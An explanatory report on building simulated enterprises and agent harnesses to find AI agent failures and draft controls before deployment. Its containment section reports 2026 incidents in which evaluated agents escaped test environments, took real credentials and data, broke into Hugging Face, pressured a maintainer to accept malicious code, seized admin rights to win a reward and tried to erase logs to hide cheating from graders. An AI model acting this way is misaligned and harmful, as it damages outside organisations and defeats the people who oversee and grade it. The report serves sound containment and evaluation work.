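# Simulated enterprises for finding AI agent failures and drafting control logic before deployment

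## What a simulated enterprise, a harness and a candidate control are

A simulated enterprise is a working imitation of a company, with databases, business software, written rules and often simulated staff and customers. It lets an AI agent do office work without touching real records, customers or money, and its builders can reset it to the same starting point as often as they like. An AI agent here is a language model that works through software tools over many steps. On an IT service desk, it might read a ticket, look up the employee who sent it, raise the ticket's priority and write a reply. The harness is the software around the model that determines what the agent sees and what it may do. When the agent fails in the simulation, developers can often fix the fault in the harness without changing the model. Such a fix is a candidate control until it passes its tests.

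### A support case and its parts

*EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated enterprise built at ServiceNow, a maker of service-desk software. It has 164 database tables and 512 tools for work ranging from email and calendars to human resources and IT service management. All of it runs in a container, a self-contained software package that a computer can delete and start afresh.

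The agent's work there is divided into cases, each consisting of one task with its starting state, its request and the check that scores it. In one case, the request is to look at a support ticket about Windows Server 2022, attach the right article from the company's knowledge base if none is attached, and email the customer a proposed solution. A written policy determines the label on the attached article: "suggested" if an automated search found it, "resolution" if it proved useful after the problem was solved, and "applied" otherwise. The request doesn't include the customer's email address, so the agent has to find the contact person through the ticket and then look that person up in the list of users.

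In the run that Malay and colleagues present, the agent found the ticket, found the article through an automated search and attached it with the label "resolution". It never sent the email because it had no address. The trace is the full record of such a run, including every tool call, reply and change to the data. In *AI Harness Engineering*, a paper on coding agents, Zhong and Zhu (2026) recommend that a run leave eight kinds of evidence, including the tool calls, the material the agent had in view, its attempts to verify its own work and any help it got from a human. In the Windows Server case, the final database shows the label but not where the article came from. Only the trace shows the automated search that made the label wrong.

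A checker is the program or judge that decides whether a run met its goal and followed the rules. Here it is a set of database queries. One counts the rows that link this article to this ticket under the label "suggested", and another counts the solution emails sent to the customer's correct address. The agent failed both checks. Cases in EnterpriseOps-Gym have an average of 5.3 such conditions, and a run passes only if it meets all of them.

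Other simulated enterprises include simulated employees. TheAgentCompany, as *TheMCPCompany* (2025) describes it, imitates a small software firm with real programs for project management, code, chat and file storage, and language models play the employees the agent has to deal with. Its checkers give partial credit for partly completed tasks. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) uses a program to generate each company's employees, customers, contracts, tickets and chat messages as one linked graph. Imitations of commercial products then serve these records to the agent. The same settings always produce the same company.

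### The environment in formal terms

Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, describe an IT-service environment in the notation that researchers use for any agent acting in a world it can only partly see, a partially observable Markov decision process. At step $t$:

$$s_t=\bigcup_{i=1}^{N} R_i^{(t)},\qquad a_t=(\eta,P),\qquad s_{t+1}=\mathcal{T}(s_t,a_t),\qquad o_t=\mathrm{Resp}(a_t,s_{t+1})$$

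The state $s_t$ is the whole database, meaning all the records $R_i$ in each of $N$ tables. It includes every open ticket, every piece of equipment and its holder, and every employee's clearance level. An action $a_t$ is the name of a tool, $\eta$, with its parameters $P$ filled in, such as "assign asset" with an asset number and an employee. The transition rule $\mathcal{T}$ gives the next state. In a company, it covers everything the software does in response to the action, including automatic rules that nobody mentioned to the agent. The observation $o_t$ is what the software returns to the agent, usually a success message, an error code or the record the agent asked for.

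The automatic rules make the transition hard to foresee. The environment of Gupta and colleagues has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, and they give an example involving two of the workflows. An agent has to assign two pieces of equipment to an employee whose clearance is high enough for both. One workflow lowers an employee's clearance by one level when the employee has more than three assets. Another responds to clearance changes by removing any asset above the employee's new level. Each of the agent's calls returns a success message, but in the background the first workflow triggers the second, and the assignment ends up breaking the rules.

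Gupta and colleagues then gave agents a log of every changed field along with the tool's reply, and the success rate rose as much as sevenfold. Much of the trouble therefore came from agents not seeing what had changed. This fix doesn't transfer directly to a live service desk, because such logs are slow and costly and often need higher access rights than an agent would have.

This description doesn't include a score, but *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines one as a function of the task, the starting state, the sequence of actions and feedback, the resulting state and the outcome. In the company example, the score depends on whether the employee got the laptop, whether the agent followed the policy and whether everything else stayed the same. The shorthand $r(\tau,x)$ means the score of trace $\tau$ on case $x$.

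Resetting means returning to the same $s_0$. In the service-management world of *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026), the researchers load the same 252 records into nine tables before every run, so that no agent starts with changes left by another. Two runs from the same starting point can still diverge because a language model's output varies. Developers can therefore learn little from a single pass or failure, so they look at average scores over repeated runs and many cases.

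### What counts as a harness

*Harness Engineering* (2026) credits the spread of the recent formula "agent = model + harness" to a series of articles Trivedy wrote for the software firm LangChain in early 2026. It finds the first use of the phrase "harness engineering" in a passing remark by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto in February 2026.

*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) traces the word "harness" from the tack of a draught horse to software. In software testing, a test harness is the set of scripts and stand-ins that run a program under observation. In machine learning, an evaluation harness runs a system on standard tasks and grades it. A simulated enterprise has both an evaluation harness and an agent harness on the same computer, so the two are easy to confuse. The evaluation harness starts the cases and calls the checkers. The agent harness runs while the agent works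 and is deployed with it in the real workplace. In this report, "harness" alone means the agent harness.

Macedo sets four conditions, each necessary and all together sufficient, and gives each a threshold. The service-desk instances in the table are illustrations.

| Condition | What falls short of it | On a service desk |
|---|---|---|
| A loop in which the next step depends on what the last one returned | A fixed sequence: retrieve, generate, format | The agent reads the ticket and only then picks a tool |
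| An interface through which the model can change its surroundings | Read-only access, or suggestions in text | A tool that reassigns tickets |
| Selection, by content, of what enters and leaves the model's context | Cutting the oldest text when the window is full | Keeping the priority policy in view and dropping a stale search result |
| At least one control that works whether or not the model cooperates | An entry in a log | A check that blocks closing a ticket without a resolution note |

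A code editor's autocomplete has no harness by these criteria, and neither does a pipeline that always runs the same steps. A very small program can qualify as a harness, such as Macedo's example of a loop that reruns a software project's tests at each step and reports success only when they pass.

Others define a harness differently. Xu and colleagues say even a question-answering system can have one, which only assembles the question and source material and returns the model's answer. *AutoSaddler* (2026) calls the scope of the term unsettled and restricts itself to prompts, tools and the control code that runs between steps. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) divide the editable software into four parts: context and state, control of the loop, the interface for actions, and verification with recovery. Macedo's third condition seems the most disputable. He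 argues that any task of several steps accumulates material that competes for the model's attention. But the expert solutions in EnterpriseOps-Gym average about nine steps, and a plain loop that keeps every reply may work well enough over that length. Such a loop can also fail, leave a trace and be repaired like any other harness.

The fourth condition matters more for repairing failures, because it separates a control from a request. A prompt instruction to check the customer's identity is part of the harness, but it works only if the model follows it. A control is a rule or piece of code in the harness that checks, blocks, corrects or orders the agent's actions, and it works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. On a service desk, a control might block a password reset until the identity check has succeeded. Several controls together are called control logic. Macedo uses the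 narrower term "guardrail" for the parts that limit the agent, whereas a control may also help the agent, for example by correcting a badly formatted date before the call goes out.

### Changing the harness instead of the model

The wrong label in the Windows Server case shows the difference between the two ways of repairing an agent. To retrain the model, developers would collect many runs with correct labels and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned. They would then have to find out whether the new habit holds and whether some other habit has suffered, since nobody can open the weights and read the rule about labels in them. A control for the same failure could be a few lines that run before each attempt to attach an article. This sketch is illustrative and does not come from the benchmark:

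```
before attach_article(ticket, article, label):
    if article came from an automated search in this run
       and label is not "suggested":
        reject the call and return the policy on labels
```

The head of the service desk can read this sketch and object to it. For example, an article that a search turned up and that later proved useful seems to fall under two branches of the policy, and the sketch applies only one of them. Developers can run the old cases with and without these lines and compare the results. If the lines do harm, deleting them restores the earlier harness exactly. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Code as Agent Harness* that people can verify what code does because a machine can execute it, and can diagnose failures because they can inspect the intermediate steps. In *StarHarness*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) keep each candidate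 as a git diff, a line-by-line record of a change, and revert it if it fails.

The agent might have avoided its other mistake if a tool had returned the customer contact's email address along with the ticket. No blocking rule would have provided that address. Changing the tool is also a candidate, though it is not a control.

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) states the whole task in one line, with $M$ for the model and $H$ for the harness:

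$$\max_{H} J(M,H),\qquad J(M,H)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(\tau,x)\,]$$

The developer keeps $M$ fixed and looks for the harness with the highest average score over cases and runs. Shah and Kathrotia add two constraints. The average run must stay within a budget of tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, and the new harness must do no worse than the old one on cases set aside for validation. Without the second constraint, a harness could score higher on the cases its author had studied but lower on all the others.

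An agent can benefit from both routes. Xu and colleagues report on a project by Mercor and SkyRL that trained a model on 1,928 expert-written office tasks. Correcting the tools and the way their replies were handled improved the agent before its weights were trained. Training then raised the success rate on held-out tasks from 16.11% to 27.29%. It made sense to fix the tools first, because the rewards used in training would otherwise have partly reflected the tools' faults.

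### Where the practice comes from

Software teams have long tested new releases in a staging environment, a copy of the live system that customers cannot reach. ServiceNow gives developers free instances of its platform for such experiments, and *World of Workflows* runs on one. Robotics engineers similarly train robots in simulators before risking the hardware. Gupta and colleagues point out that robotics methods do not transfer directly to companies, because a robot's simulator computes continuous motion from dense sensor readings, while a company consists of discrete records and rules. Roboticists' long-standing concern that behaviour in a simulator may not match behaviour outside it still applies.

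Treating the harness as the thing to improve is a more recent idea. Shah and Kathrotia divide its history into three generations. In the first, engineers read failed runs by hand and wrote better prompts, tools and retry loops. In the second, programs began to search for better prompts and workflows automatically, but did not change the harness's running code. In the third, that code can also be revised, sometimes by the same model that runs inside it. In *Self-Harness* (2026), for example, the model and evaluator stay fixed while the model proposes small edits based on recurring failures. The system merges the accepted edits and logs the rejected ones.

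### The procedure in six steps

Builders first create a simulated enterprise that can be reset, along with a set of cases and a checker for each. Developers then run the agent through each case, usually several times, which produces traces with the checkers' verdicts attached.

Classifying failures begins with attribution, which means deciding whether the fault lay in the model, the harness, a tool, the written policy, the simulation or the checker. Shah and Kathrotia advise against editing the harness if the tools worked, the agent had the facts in its context and every attempt still failed on the substance of the task, because the limit is then in the model. Failures with the same mechanism form a failure class, such as "the agent labels a searched article as a proven solution". This step produces a description of each class that is precise enough to recognise it in a new trace.

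A person or a program uses that description to draft a candidate control, which is a concrete change to the harness. Testing compares the agent with and without the candidate, especially on held-out cases, which the candidate's author has never seen. This produces a measured gain or loss and a list of any new failures. Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping the grading scripts in read-only storage throughout, so that an automated author cannot improve its score by rewriting the test. Their loop has only four stages (diagnose, propose, validate, deploy) because they count running the cases as part of diagnosis and take the environment as given.

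Release is the decision about whether the changed agent may do live work, and within what limits. The agent's first weeks on a real service desk then produce traces that no simulation contained, and the builders can turn the failures in those traces into new cases.

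## Why failures are collected in simulation first, and what keeps that safe

A company could also find an agent's failures by putting it to work on the live service desk and reading its traces. Those failures would be genuine, with no risk that a simulation had distorted them. As intermediate options, developers can run the agent in a staging copy, which usually contains the company's real records, or replay logs, giving the agent recorded requests and tool replies from past work. The argument for starting with a simulated enterprise is that developers can avoid harm there, reset the state, repeat a case with one thing changed, see everything that changed and make rare situations common. Some of these advantages also apply to the other methods.

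### Five advantages and their limits

An agent that pays an invoice twice in a simulated enterprise damages only records that the developers were going to delete anyway. A staging copy gives similar protection once engineers cut its links to the mail server and the payment provider, but they often keep some of those links to test them. Log replay avoids this risk because it executes nothing. A live agent can do harm from its first ticket. The company can reduce that harm by requiring staff to approve each action, but this also hides some failures, because staff correct mistakes before the consequences develop. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) says failures found in staging are orders of magnitude cheaper to fix than failures found in production, though it gives no figures for agents.

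Resetting undoes only the changes that the snapshot covers. In staging, engineers can restore their own databases from a backup, but restoring them doesn't undo what the agent wrote to a service hosted by another firm. In live use, engineers also can't take back emails the agent has sent.

The third advantage is that developers can compare results fairly by running the same ticket with and without a new rule, several times each. If they sent half the tickets on a live desk to each version, the two versions would get different tickets, so developers would need many more tickets to see the same effect.

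Log replay is weakest here. A log contains a sequence of actions and replies, $(a_1,o_1,\dots,a_n,o_n)$, and each reply $o_t$ is correct only for the recorded action $a_t$. When a new rule leads the agent to do something else, the log has no reply to give. If the agent departs from the log with probability $d$ at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance that the replay is still valid after $n$ steps is

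$$(1-d)^n .$$

With $d=0.1$ and nine steps, that is about 39%. Replay reveals least about the candidates that change the agent's behaviour most, because they diverge from the log sooner. It works well for the narrower task of passing old logs through a candidate control and counting the recorded calls it would have rejected, including the correct ones.

Fourth, a checker in a simulated enterprise can compare every table before and after a run, so it can catch a background workflow that breaks a rule while the agent receives a success message. In staging, developers can usually do this only for the company's own databases, and logs contain only what somebody chose to record. On a live desk, it may take weeks to learn whether the customer's problem went away, and in a simulation nobody ever learns this because the customer doesn't exist. Comparing tables also doesn't determine which results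 are correct. Huo and colleagues note that several different answers to one request may be acceptable, so a checker has to accept those answers and still catch errors.

The last advantage is that a simulation can produce rare situations as often as the builder wants. Suppose one ticket in 2,000 comes from a dismissed employee who wants access restored. A desk that handles 10,000 tickets a month would see about five of these, while a builder can write 200 variants and run them all overnight. A builder can also make a tool time out on every run. Developers seem to make little use of this so far. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7 to 8% of tests covered security, performance, resilience and similar requirements. Somebody still has to think of the rare situation or find it in a log, and the failure rate on a set full of rare cases is, by itself, a poor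 guide to the rate at work.

| | Simulated enterprise | Staging copy | Log replay | Live observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | Yes, if contained | Mostly, without outside links | Yes, apart from privacy | No, though approvals reduce it |
| Reset | Yes | Own systems only | Yes, for recorded inputs | No |
| Same case, one change | Yes | Yes, as far as reset works | Until the agent leaves the log | No, only different cases |
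| Full state visible | Yes | Own databases only | Only logged items | Partly, and late |
| Rare situations on demand | Any that builders think of | Any that builders think of | Only past ones | No |
| Real software and people | No | Real software only | Real but frozen | Yes |

The simulated enterprise's advantages in the other rows come with the drawback in the last one. Staging, unlike the simulation, has the company's real software with all its automatic rules, and Huo and colleagues advise organisations to run complete workflows in a staging environment that mirrors production before they deploy an agent. The methods therefore work best in sequence, with many runs in the simulated enterprise, fewer in staging, and then limited live work.

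### Privacy of copied company data

Staging copies and logs contain real people's data. A copied database has the same salaries, sick notes and home addresses as the original, but more employees can usually open it and the company monitors it less closely. Running an agent on it makes more copies. Every record the agent opens goes into the model's context, which often means sending it to an outside provider. The record also goes into the trace, which developers read and may turn into new test cases. Deleting the staging database doesn't delete these copies, so a customer who asked the company to erase her data could still appear in a two-year-old test case.

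Replacing names gives people only limited protection, because ticket text is also full of phone numbers and remarks about colleagues. A few ordinary facts can also identify someone, such as who ran the Lisbon office and went on leave in March. Heavier masking can break the links between records. For example, a customer may get one invented name in a ticket and another in the contract, and the agent then fails for a reason that wouldn't exist with the real records.

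Generated records avoid most of this, as long as the generator doesn't reproduce real records it was given as examples. A reasonable compromise is to take only totals and proportions from the company's data, such as the share of tickets with no contact address, and generate records that match them.

### Failures that the agent's own work creates

The main argument against relying on simulation is that an agent at work creates some of the situations in which it later fails. In a simulated enterprise, the builder chooses the starting state of every case. On a live desk, the starting state of one ticket depends on how the agent left the ticket before it:

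$$s_0^{(k+1)}=g\big(s_T^{(k)},u_k\big)$$

Here $s_T^{(k)}$ is the state at the end of ticket $k$, and $u_k$ is everything people did in the meantime. If the agent labels an unproven article as a "resolution", a later search for proven solutions may return it, and the agent may send it to other customers. People also respond to the agent. Staff who have approved 500 correct replies may stop reading them carefully, and customers may learn which phrases get them a refund.

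OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes such a process in the company's own training and test runs. On 8 May 2026, an agent had a spreadsheet task that referred to files it couldn't reach. While trying to get them, it happened to leave a file in a software-package service that many runs shared. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem left a note there asking whether another agent had the file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. Each run had its own isolated container, but the shared service kept its contents between runs. A developer who tested one agent in a fully reset environment would have found no message board.

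The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw something similar on the public internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

Both examples come from training or testing, so they also show that a test environment can produce such failures if its state persists. Builders can run a simulated month of tickets without resetting in between, then reset the whole month. This would probably expose the mislabelled article, but it would be much less reliable for the inattentive staff and the customers who learn, because simulated people react only in the ways their model produces. Huo and colleagues accept that even well-tested agents fail in production under conditions nobody anticipated. A clean result in simulation therefore leaves some failures undiscovered, but real customers should not have to encounter the ones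 a simulation could have caught.

### How containment failed in 2026

A simulated enterprise prevents harm only as long as the agent can't reach anything real. In the summer of 2026, several AI developers and AISI disclosed tests in which agents did reach real systems. These were mainly cybersecurity tests in which the testers had told the agents to attack simulated targets and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. An agent that has to close tickets has much less reason to attack anything, so the frequency of these incidents doesn't carry over to office simulations, but the same mistakes in setting up the environment could happen there too.

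Some tests meant to be isolated have had internet access without anyone realising. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, a Claude model had reached the internet and gained access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the environments, had left access open. In four of the six runs, the invented target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither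 had noticed anything.

The false statement in the prompt made matters worse because the models mistook real systems for part of the simulation. In the four runs with the shared name, the model eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. A newer internal model stopped when it reached the same conclusion about its own target. Anthropic warns against reading much into three incidents that were not a controlled comparison, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported in October that METR, an independent evaluation organisation, was still investigating them. In an office simulation, telling an agent that the company is invented does not close any connection to real systems and may make the agent less careful.

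The scenario with the shared name, described in Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database, so the environment was itself a kind of simulated company. Irregular's engineers had missed the domain and believed that the invented name matched no real entity. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that its models had exploited a real site in the same way, and ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* lists a disclosure by Meta among those from environments that Irregular operated. Irregular says its customers' later disclosures all concern the issue first reported on 30 July, so counting them separately would overstate the number of failures. But Anthropic describes three different scenarios, and the shared name explains only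 one of them, so the open internet access was the more general fault.

According to Irregular, this happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, someone who read 500 complete traces would have about a 5% chance of finding at least one example. Reading traces can't show that an environment is closed, so engineers have to test the boundary directly.

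OpenAI's test environment had a boundary, but its agents broke through it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff linked it to a cybersecurity test, and those on call advised that the run did not have to stop. In early July, the agents' activity brought down the shared package service. OpenAI rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet the next day. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for solutions to their test tasks. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July.

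Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the outside analysis by METR and Redwood Research covers only 7 to 13 July. Information about the earlier warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

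OpenAI's findings suggest that an agent may look for a way around its environment's limits when it can't complete a task as intended. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the cybersecurity test, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The spreadsheet task in May was also impossible, by accident. In another training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent gained administrator rights on its machine, changed the time and received a reward for it. A missing file or a wrong permission in a service-desk case could lead a persistent agent to do something similar.

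AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of 122 runs, it found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. No agent escaped from the isolated machine it ran on, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI stopped every run within about an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test while it ran.

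The harness also affects the risk. In preliminary experiments after the July incident, OpenAI gave its models the production harness and system prompt of Codex, its coding agent. Their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its level under a plain research prompt. This is a good reason to test an agent with the full harness it will have in deployment. But developers also have to run the agent without a candidate control to measure its effect, and those runs need reliable containment too.

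### What to verify before the first run

The incidents suggest six conditions. Each needs a test, because in several incidents people believed a condition held when it did not.

| Condition | Test before the first run |
|---|---|
| No route to outside systems | From inside the environment, try to reach the internet, the company network and anything other runs share. Every attempt should fail and raise an alert. |
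| No working credentials | Search the machines, records and documents for keys and passwords, and confirm that none opens a real system. |
| Synthetic identities and data | Compare invented names, domains, email addresses and phone numbers with real ones. |
| Logging outside the agent's reach | With the agent's own permissions, try to change or delete a log entry. |
| A tested stop | Halt a full batch of runs and time it. Repeat the test with nobody answering the alert. |
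| A named person for each condition | That person confirms the result in writing, with the date and the version of the setup. |

Official guidance for high-risk tests recommends similar safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises voluntary practices that three US agencies published in October 2026. The agencies recommend infrastructure that operators use once and discard, and a strict list of permitted network destinations. They also recommend that, after an incident, operators confirm that monitoring, logging and shutdown work before restarting any agent. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, adds short-lived credentials and warns against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards.

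The simulation usually has to keep one outside connection, because most agents and simulated users call a language model on a provider's servers, using a working key. Developers can run the part of the harness that makes these calls on a separate machine and let the machine that runs the tools contact only the simulated software. They also need to test for indirect routes to the internet. OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet access, but its agents could still get out through the shared package service.

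The log condition comes from OpenAI's finding that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automated grader. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the records its graders and monitors used.

A stop also needs a rule for when to use it. Under OpenAI's new procedure, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. The threshold for stopping a simulated enterprise can be even lower, because a false alarm wastes only some computing time and the developers can restart the same cases.

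Naming one person for each condition guards against the kind of misunderstanding that arose between Anthropic and Irregular. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for companies that buy such tests, asks whether an evaluator who discovers a faulty configuration months later could tell which customers' runs had used it. Nobody could do so without a written record of versions and approvals.

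Name checks can go out of date because people register new domains all the time, so Irregular now recommends repeating them before every run. For web and email addresses, builders can avoid the problem by using the domain endings that internet standards reserve for testing, which nobody can register.

Closing the environment makes it somewhat less realistic. Irregular argues that attack scenarios without internet access can lose their value as tests, since real attackers use the internet. AISI now requires a justification for each decision to grant access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute could resume most of its evaluations after tightening access, adding live monitoring and reviewing its test designs. An office agent seldom needs the open internet. If a case requires it to look up a supplier's manual, the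 builder can store a copy inside the simulation.

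## Building the simulated enterprise

A closed environment has to contain everything the agent would otherwise look up, call or ask for. It needs seven parts: records, tools, permissions, written policy, automatic workflows, a clock and people. Leaving a part out hides the failures that depend on it, and some omissions also cause failures that would not happen at the real company.

### The parts and what their absence hides

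Most office tasks begin with a search, so the records need enough rows for the search to go wrong. If a simulated service desk has only one customer called Maria Lopes, a test can't show whether the agent checks which Maria Lopes is writing. An average task in EnterpriseOps-Gym involves 24.9 tables and 3,443 rows, and Malay and colleagues had annotators add tables and records wherever a task needed them. Records also have to match across applications. *CrossEnv* (2026) points out that when builders fill each application separately, the same object may be missing from one of them or have conflicting details. A customer who exists in the ticket system but not in billing can make a case impossible to complete, and OpenAI's agents looked for ways around their limits mainly on tasks they couldn't complete. Real companies have such gaps too, so builders may want to include some, but they need a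 list of the ones they add.

The choice of tools can change the results more than the choice of model. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave the same models the same 330 ServiceNow tasks through different interfaces. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 11.5% of them with 83 ready-made tools and 73.6% when it wrote its own calls to the platform from a command line. In one run, the agent with ready-made tools found the iPad it had to order but had no ordering tool, so it opened a support ticket. If the live agent does have an ordering tool, a simulation without one would record a failure caused by the simulation itself, and somebody might write an unnecessary control to prevent it. Builders should therefore copy the live agent's tool list, including required fields and error messages. A few irrelevant tools seem to do little harm.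 When Malay and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to 15 extra ones, its success rate barely changed.

Permissions are easy to leave out because a simulation runs more smoothly without them. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) describes 47 simulated business applications with no authentication. No call can fail for lack of access rights, so the simulation can't test whether an agent that is denied a salary file asks for approval or tries another account. Permissions that are too tight can also make a test meaningless, because an agent shows no restraint by avoiding a tool it could never have called. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a benchmark for customer-management software from Salesforce, checks whether the agent can reach each forbidden tool.

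Without a written policy, an agent can rely on common sense. The most revealing rules contradict a sensible default, like the three labels for knowledge articles in the Windows Server case. In one AutomationBench task, two meetings overlap, and a priority policy in a spreadsheet determines which one moves. An instruction inside a policy document looks much like a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to the agent in text it will read. Shepard and Salimans avoid this confusion by mentioning the policy document in the request. That is fair to the agent, but it makes the task easier than work on a live desk, where customers don't remind the agent that a policy exists.

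If the simulated enterprise has no automatic workflows, an action changes only what the agent asked to change. The simulation then can't reproduce failures in which a permitted action triggers a forbidden one elsewhere in the database.

The simulated date matters even in short cases. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) gives agents refund requests whose answers depend on the purchase date and the return window. If the harness uses the computer's real date, every window will have closed when someone reruns the case a year later. Fixing the date solves this, but then nothing becomes overdue. Xu and colleagues point out that outside events, as well as the agent, change a workplace, and that some work stays open through approvals and waiting periods. To test whether an agent chases an approval after three days, builders need a clock they can move forward and a schedule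 of events, such as the manager replying, the ticket passing its deadline, and the customer writing again.

Finally, without simulated people, the agent can't ask anyone questions, so the first request has to contain all the information it needs. There is also nobody to mislead the agent, change their mind or insist on a refund. Builders usually have a language model play the customer. In CRM-Agent-Bench, this simulated user has a private goal and sees only the agent's replies, not its tool calls or the database. Like a real customer who hasn't yet received a bank statement, it can't tell when the agent falsely claims to have issued a refund.

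### Four ways of imitating business software

The software is the largest part to build, and there are four common ways to imitate it. The quickest to set up is a second language model that invents plausible tool replies from the agent's call, a description of the tool and the conversation so far. Adding a tool takes minutes, but there is no database behind the replies. The model may show a ticket as open ten steps after the agent closed it, or accept an employee number that doesn't exist. A checker also has no final records to query. Gupta and colleagues found that leading models consistently failed to predict the side effects of actions on a ServiceNow system. They weren't testing models as substitutes for the software, but a substitute would have to make the same predictions. Invented replies therefore seem suitable for sketching a case but too unreliable for measuring how well a control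 works.

A stateful mock is a program with its own database that computes each reply from stored records. The 47 applications in AutomationBench are mocks. They keep the form of the real interfaces, including required fields, common error codes and paginated results, but Shepard and Salimans state that the mocks don't reproduce exact production behaviour. Developers can easily build problems into a mock. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support simulation at Uber with deliberate failure states, missing data and ambiguous tool replies. However, mocks take time to program. Malay and colleagues used a team of more than 160 people for their environments and tasks, and the software vendor Atomicwork mocked 42 applications with roughly 1,800 tables for a benchmark of 89 service-desk tasks.

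*AutoGym* (2026) describes a way to reduce this work for a simulated cloud-computing account. One file defines every resource and its intended condition. A program uses that file to build the environment and compute the correct answers, so the answers always match the records.

Builders can also install the real application in a container, which includes its real rules and bugs. Bechard and colleagues did this with GitLab, a platform for managing code, and ERPNext, which handles a company's accounts, stock and orders. *EntWorld* (Mo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) combines six business applications and restores a snapshot after every task that changes data. But many commercial products run only on their vendor's servers, and a fresh installation lacks the approval steps and extra fields that a company has added over the years.

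A cloned test account can include those additions. It is a second account on the vendor's servers that has the live account's settings but not its customers. The developer instance that Gupta and colleagues used is similar, but it has the vendor's sample data and the researchers' own workflows instead of a company's. They couldn't reload a database file between runs, so they wrote a cleanup function for each type of task that finds and deletes the task's data. Such a function could miss changes that a background workflow made to other records, and the next run would then start from a slightly different state. The account also needs an outside connection and a working key, both of which a contained environment is supposed to exclude. Builders can reduce the risk with a gateway that reaches only this account and a key that works only for it.

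The costs in this table are rough estimates.

| | Cost | Reset | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies invented by a language model | Minutes per tool, then a model call for every reply | Start a new conversation, though replies will vary | Forgotten changes, impossible calls accepted |
| Stateful mock with a database | Weeks or months of programming, cheap to run | Exact, within seconds | Missing rules that the builder didn't know about |
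| Real application in a container | Days of setup, more memory and slower starts | Exact, if the snapshot covers every service | Standard settings instead of the company's |
| Cloned test account | Little programming, but licences and call limits | Cleanup scripts, slow and possibly incomplete | Leftovers from earlier runs, outside connection |

One simulated company can mix these methods. For a service desk, it makes sense to mock the calendar and chat program but use the real ticket system if possible, because its background rules cause the most surprises.

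### What an action changes in the background

Gupta and colleagues' ServiceNow system has two kinds of automation. A business rule runs immediately inside the database, for instance to fill in one field from others in the same table. A workflow can have several steps, reach other systems and trigger another workflow, as in the earlier equipment example.

The audit log in the researchers' comparison adds a set of changes, $\Delta_t$, to the tool's reply:

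$$o_t^{\text{audit}}=(o_t^{\text{tool}},\Delta_t),\qquad \Delta_t=\{(\text{table},\ \text{column},\ \text{old value},\ \text{new value}),\dots\}$$

In the equipment example, $\Delta_t$ would show that the employee's clearance fell one level and that an asset no longer has a holder. It wouldn't show why, because the rules stay hidden.

Agents with a log may still be unreliable, even after the largest gain, which was sevenfold. Only 50 of the 234 tasks in World of Workflows require the agent to complete a piece of work, which takes about 13 steps on average. On 50 tasks, a sevenfold rise could be from 4% to 28%. Another 50 tasks test whether a model notices a silent violation, and the other 134 test whether it can predict an action or the resulting log entries.

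Builders should record $\Delta_t$ in every run but withhold it from the agent unless the live agent will have it too. Developers and the checker can then see the damage, while the agent works with only the information it will have once deployed. Showing the agent a log that the live agent won't have hides the failures the workflows were designed to produce.

### Six designs

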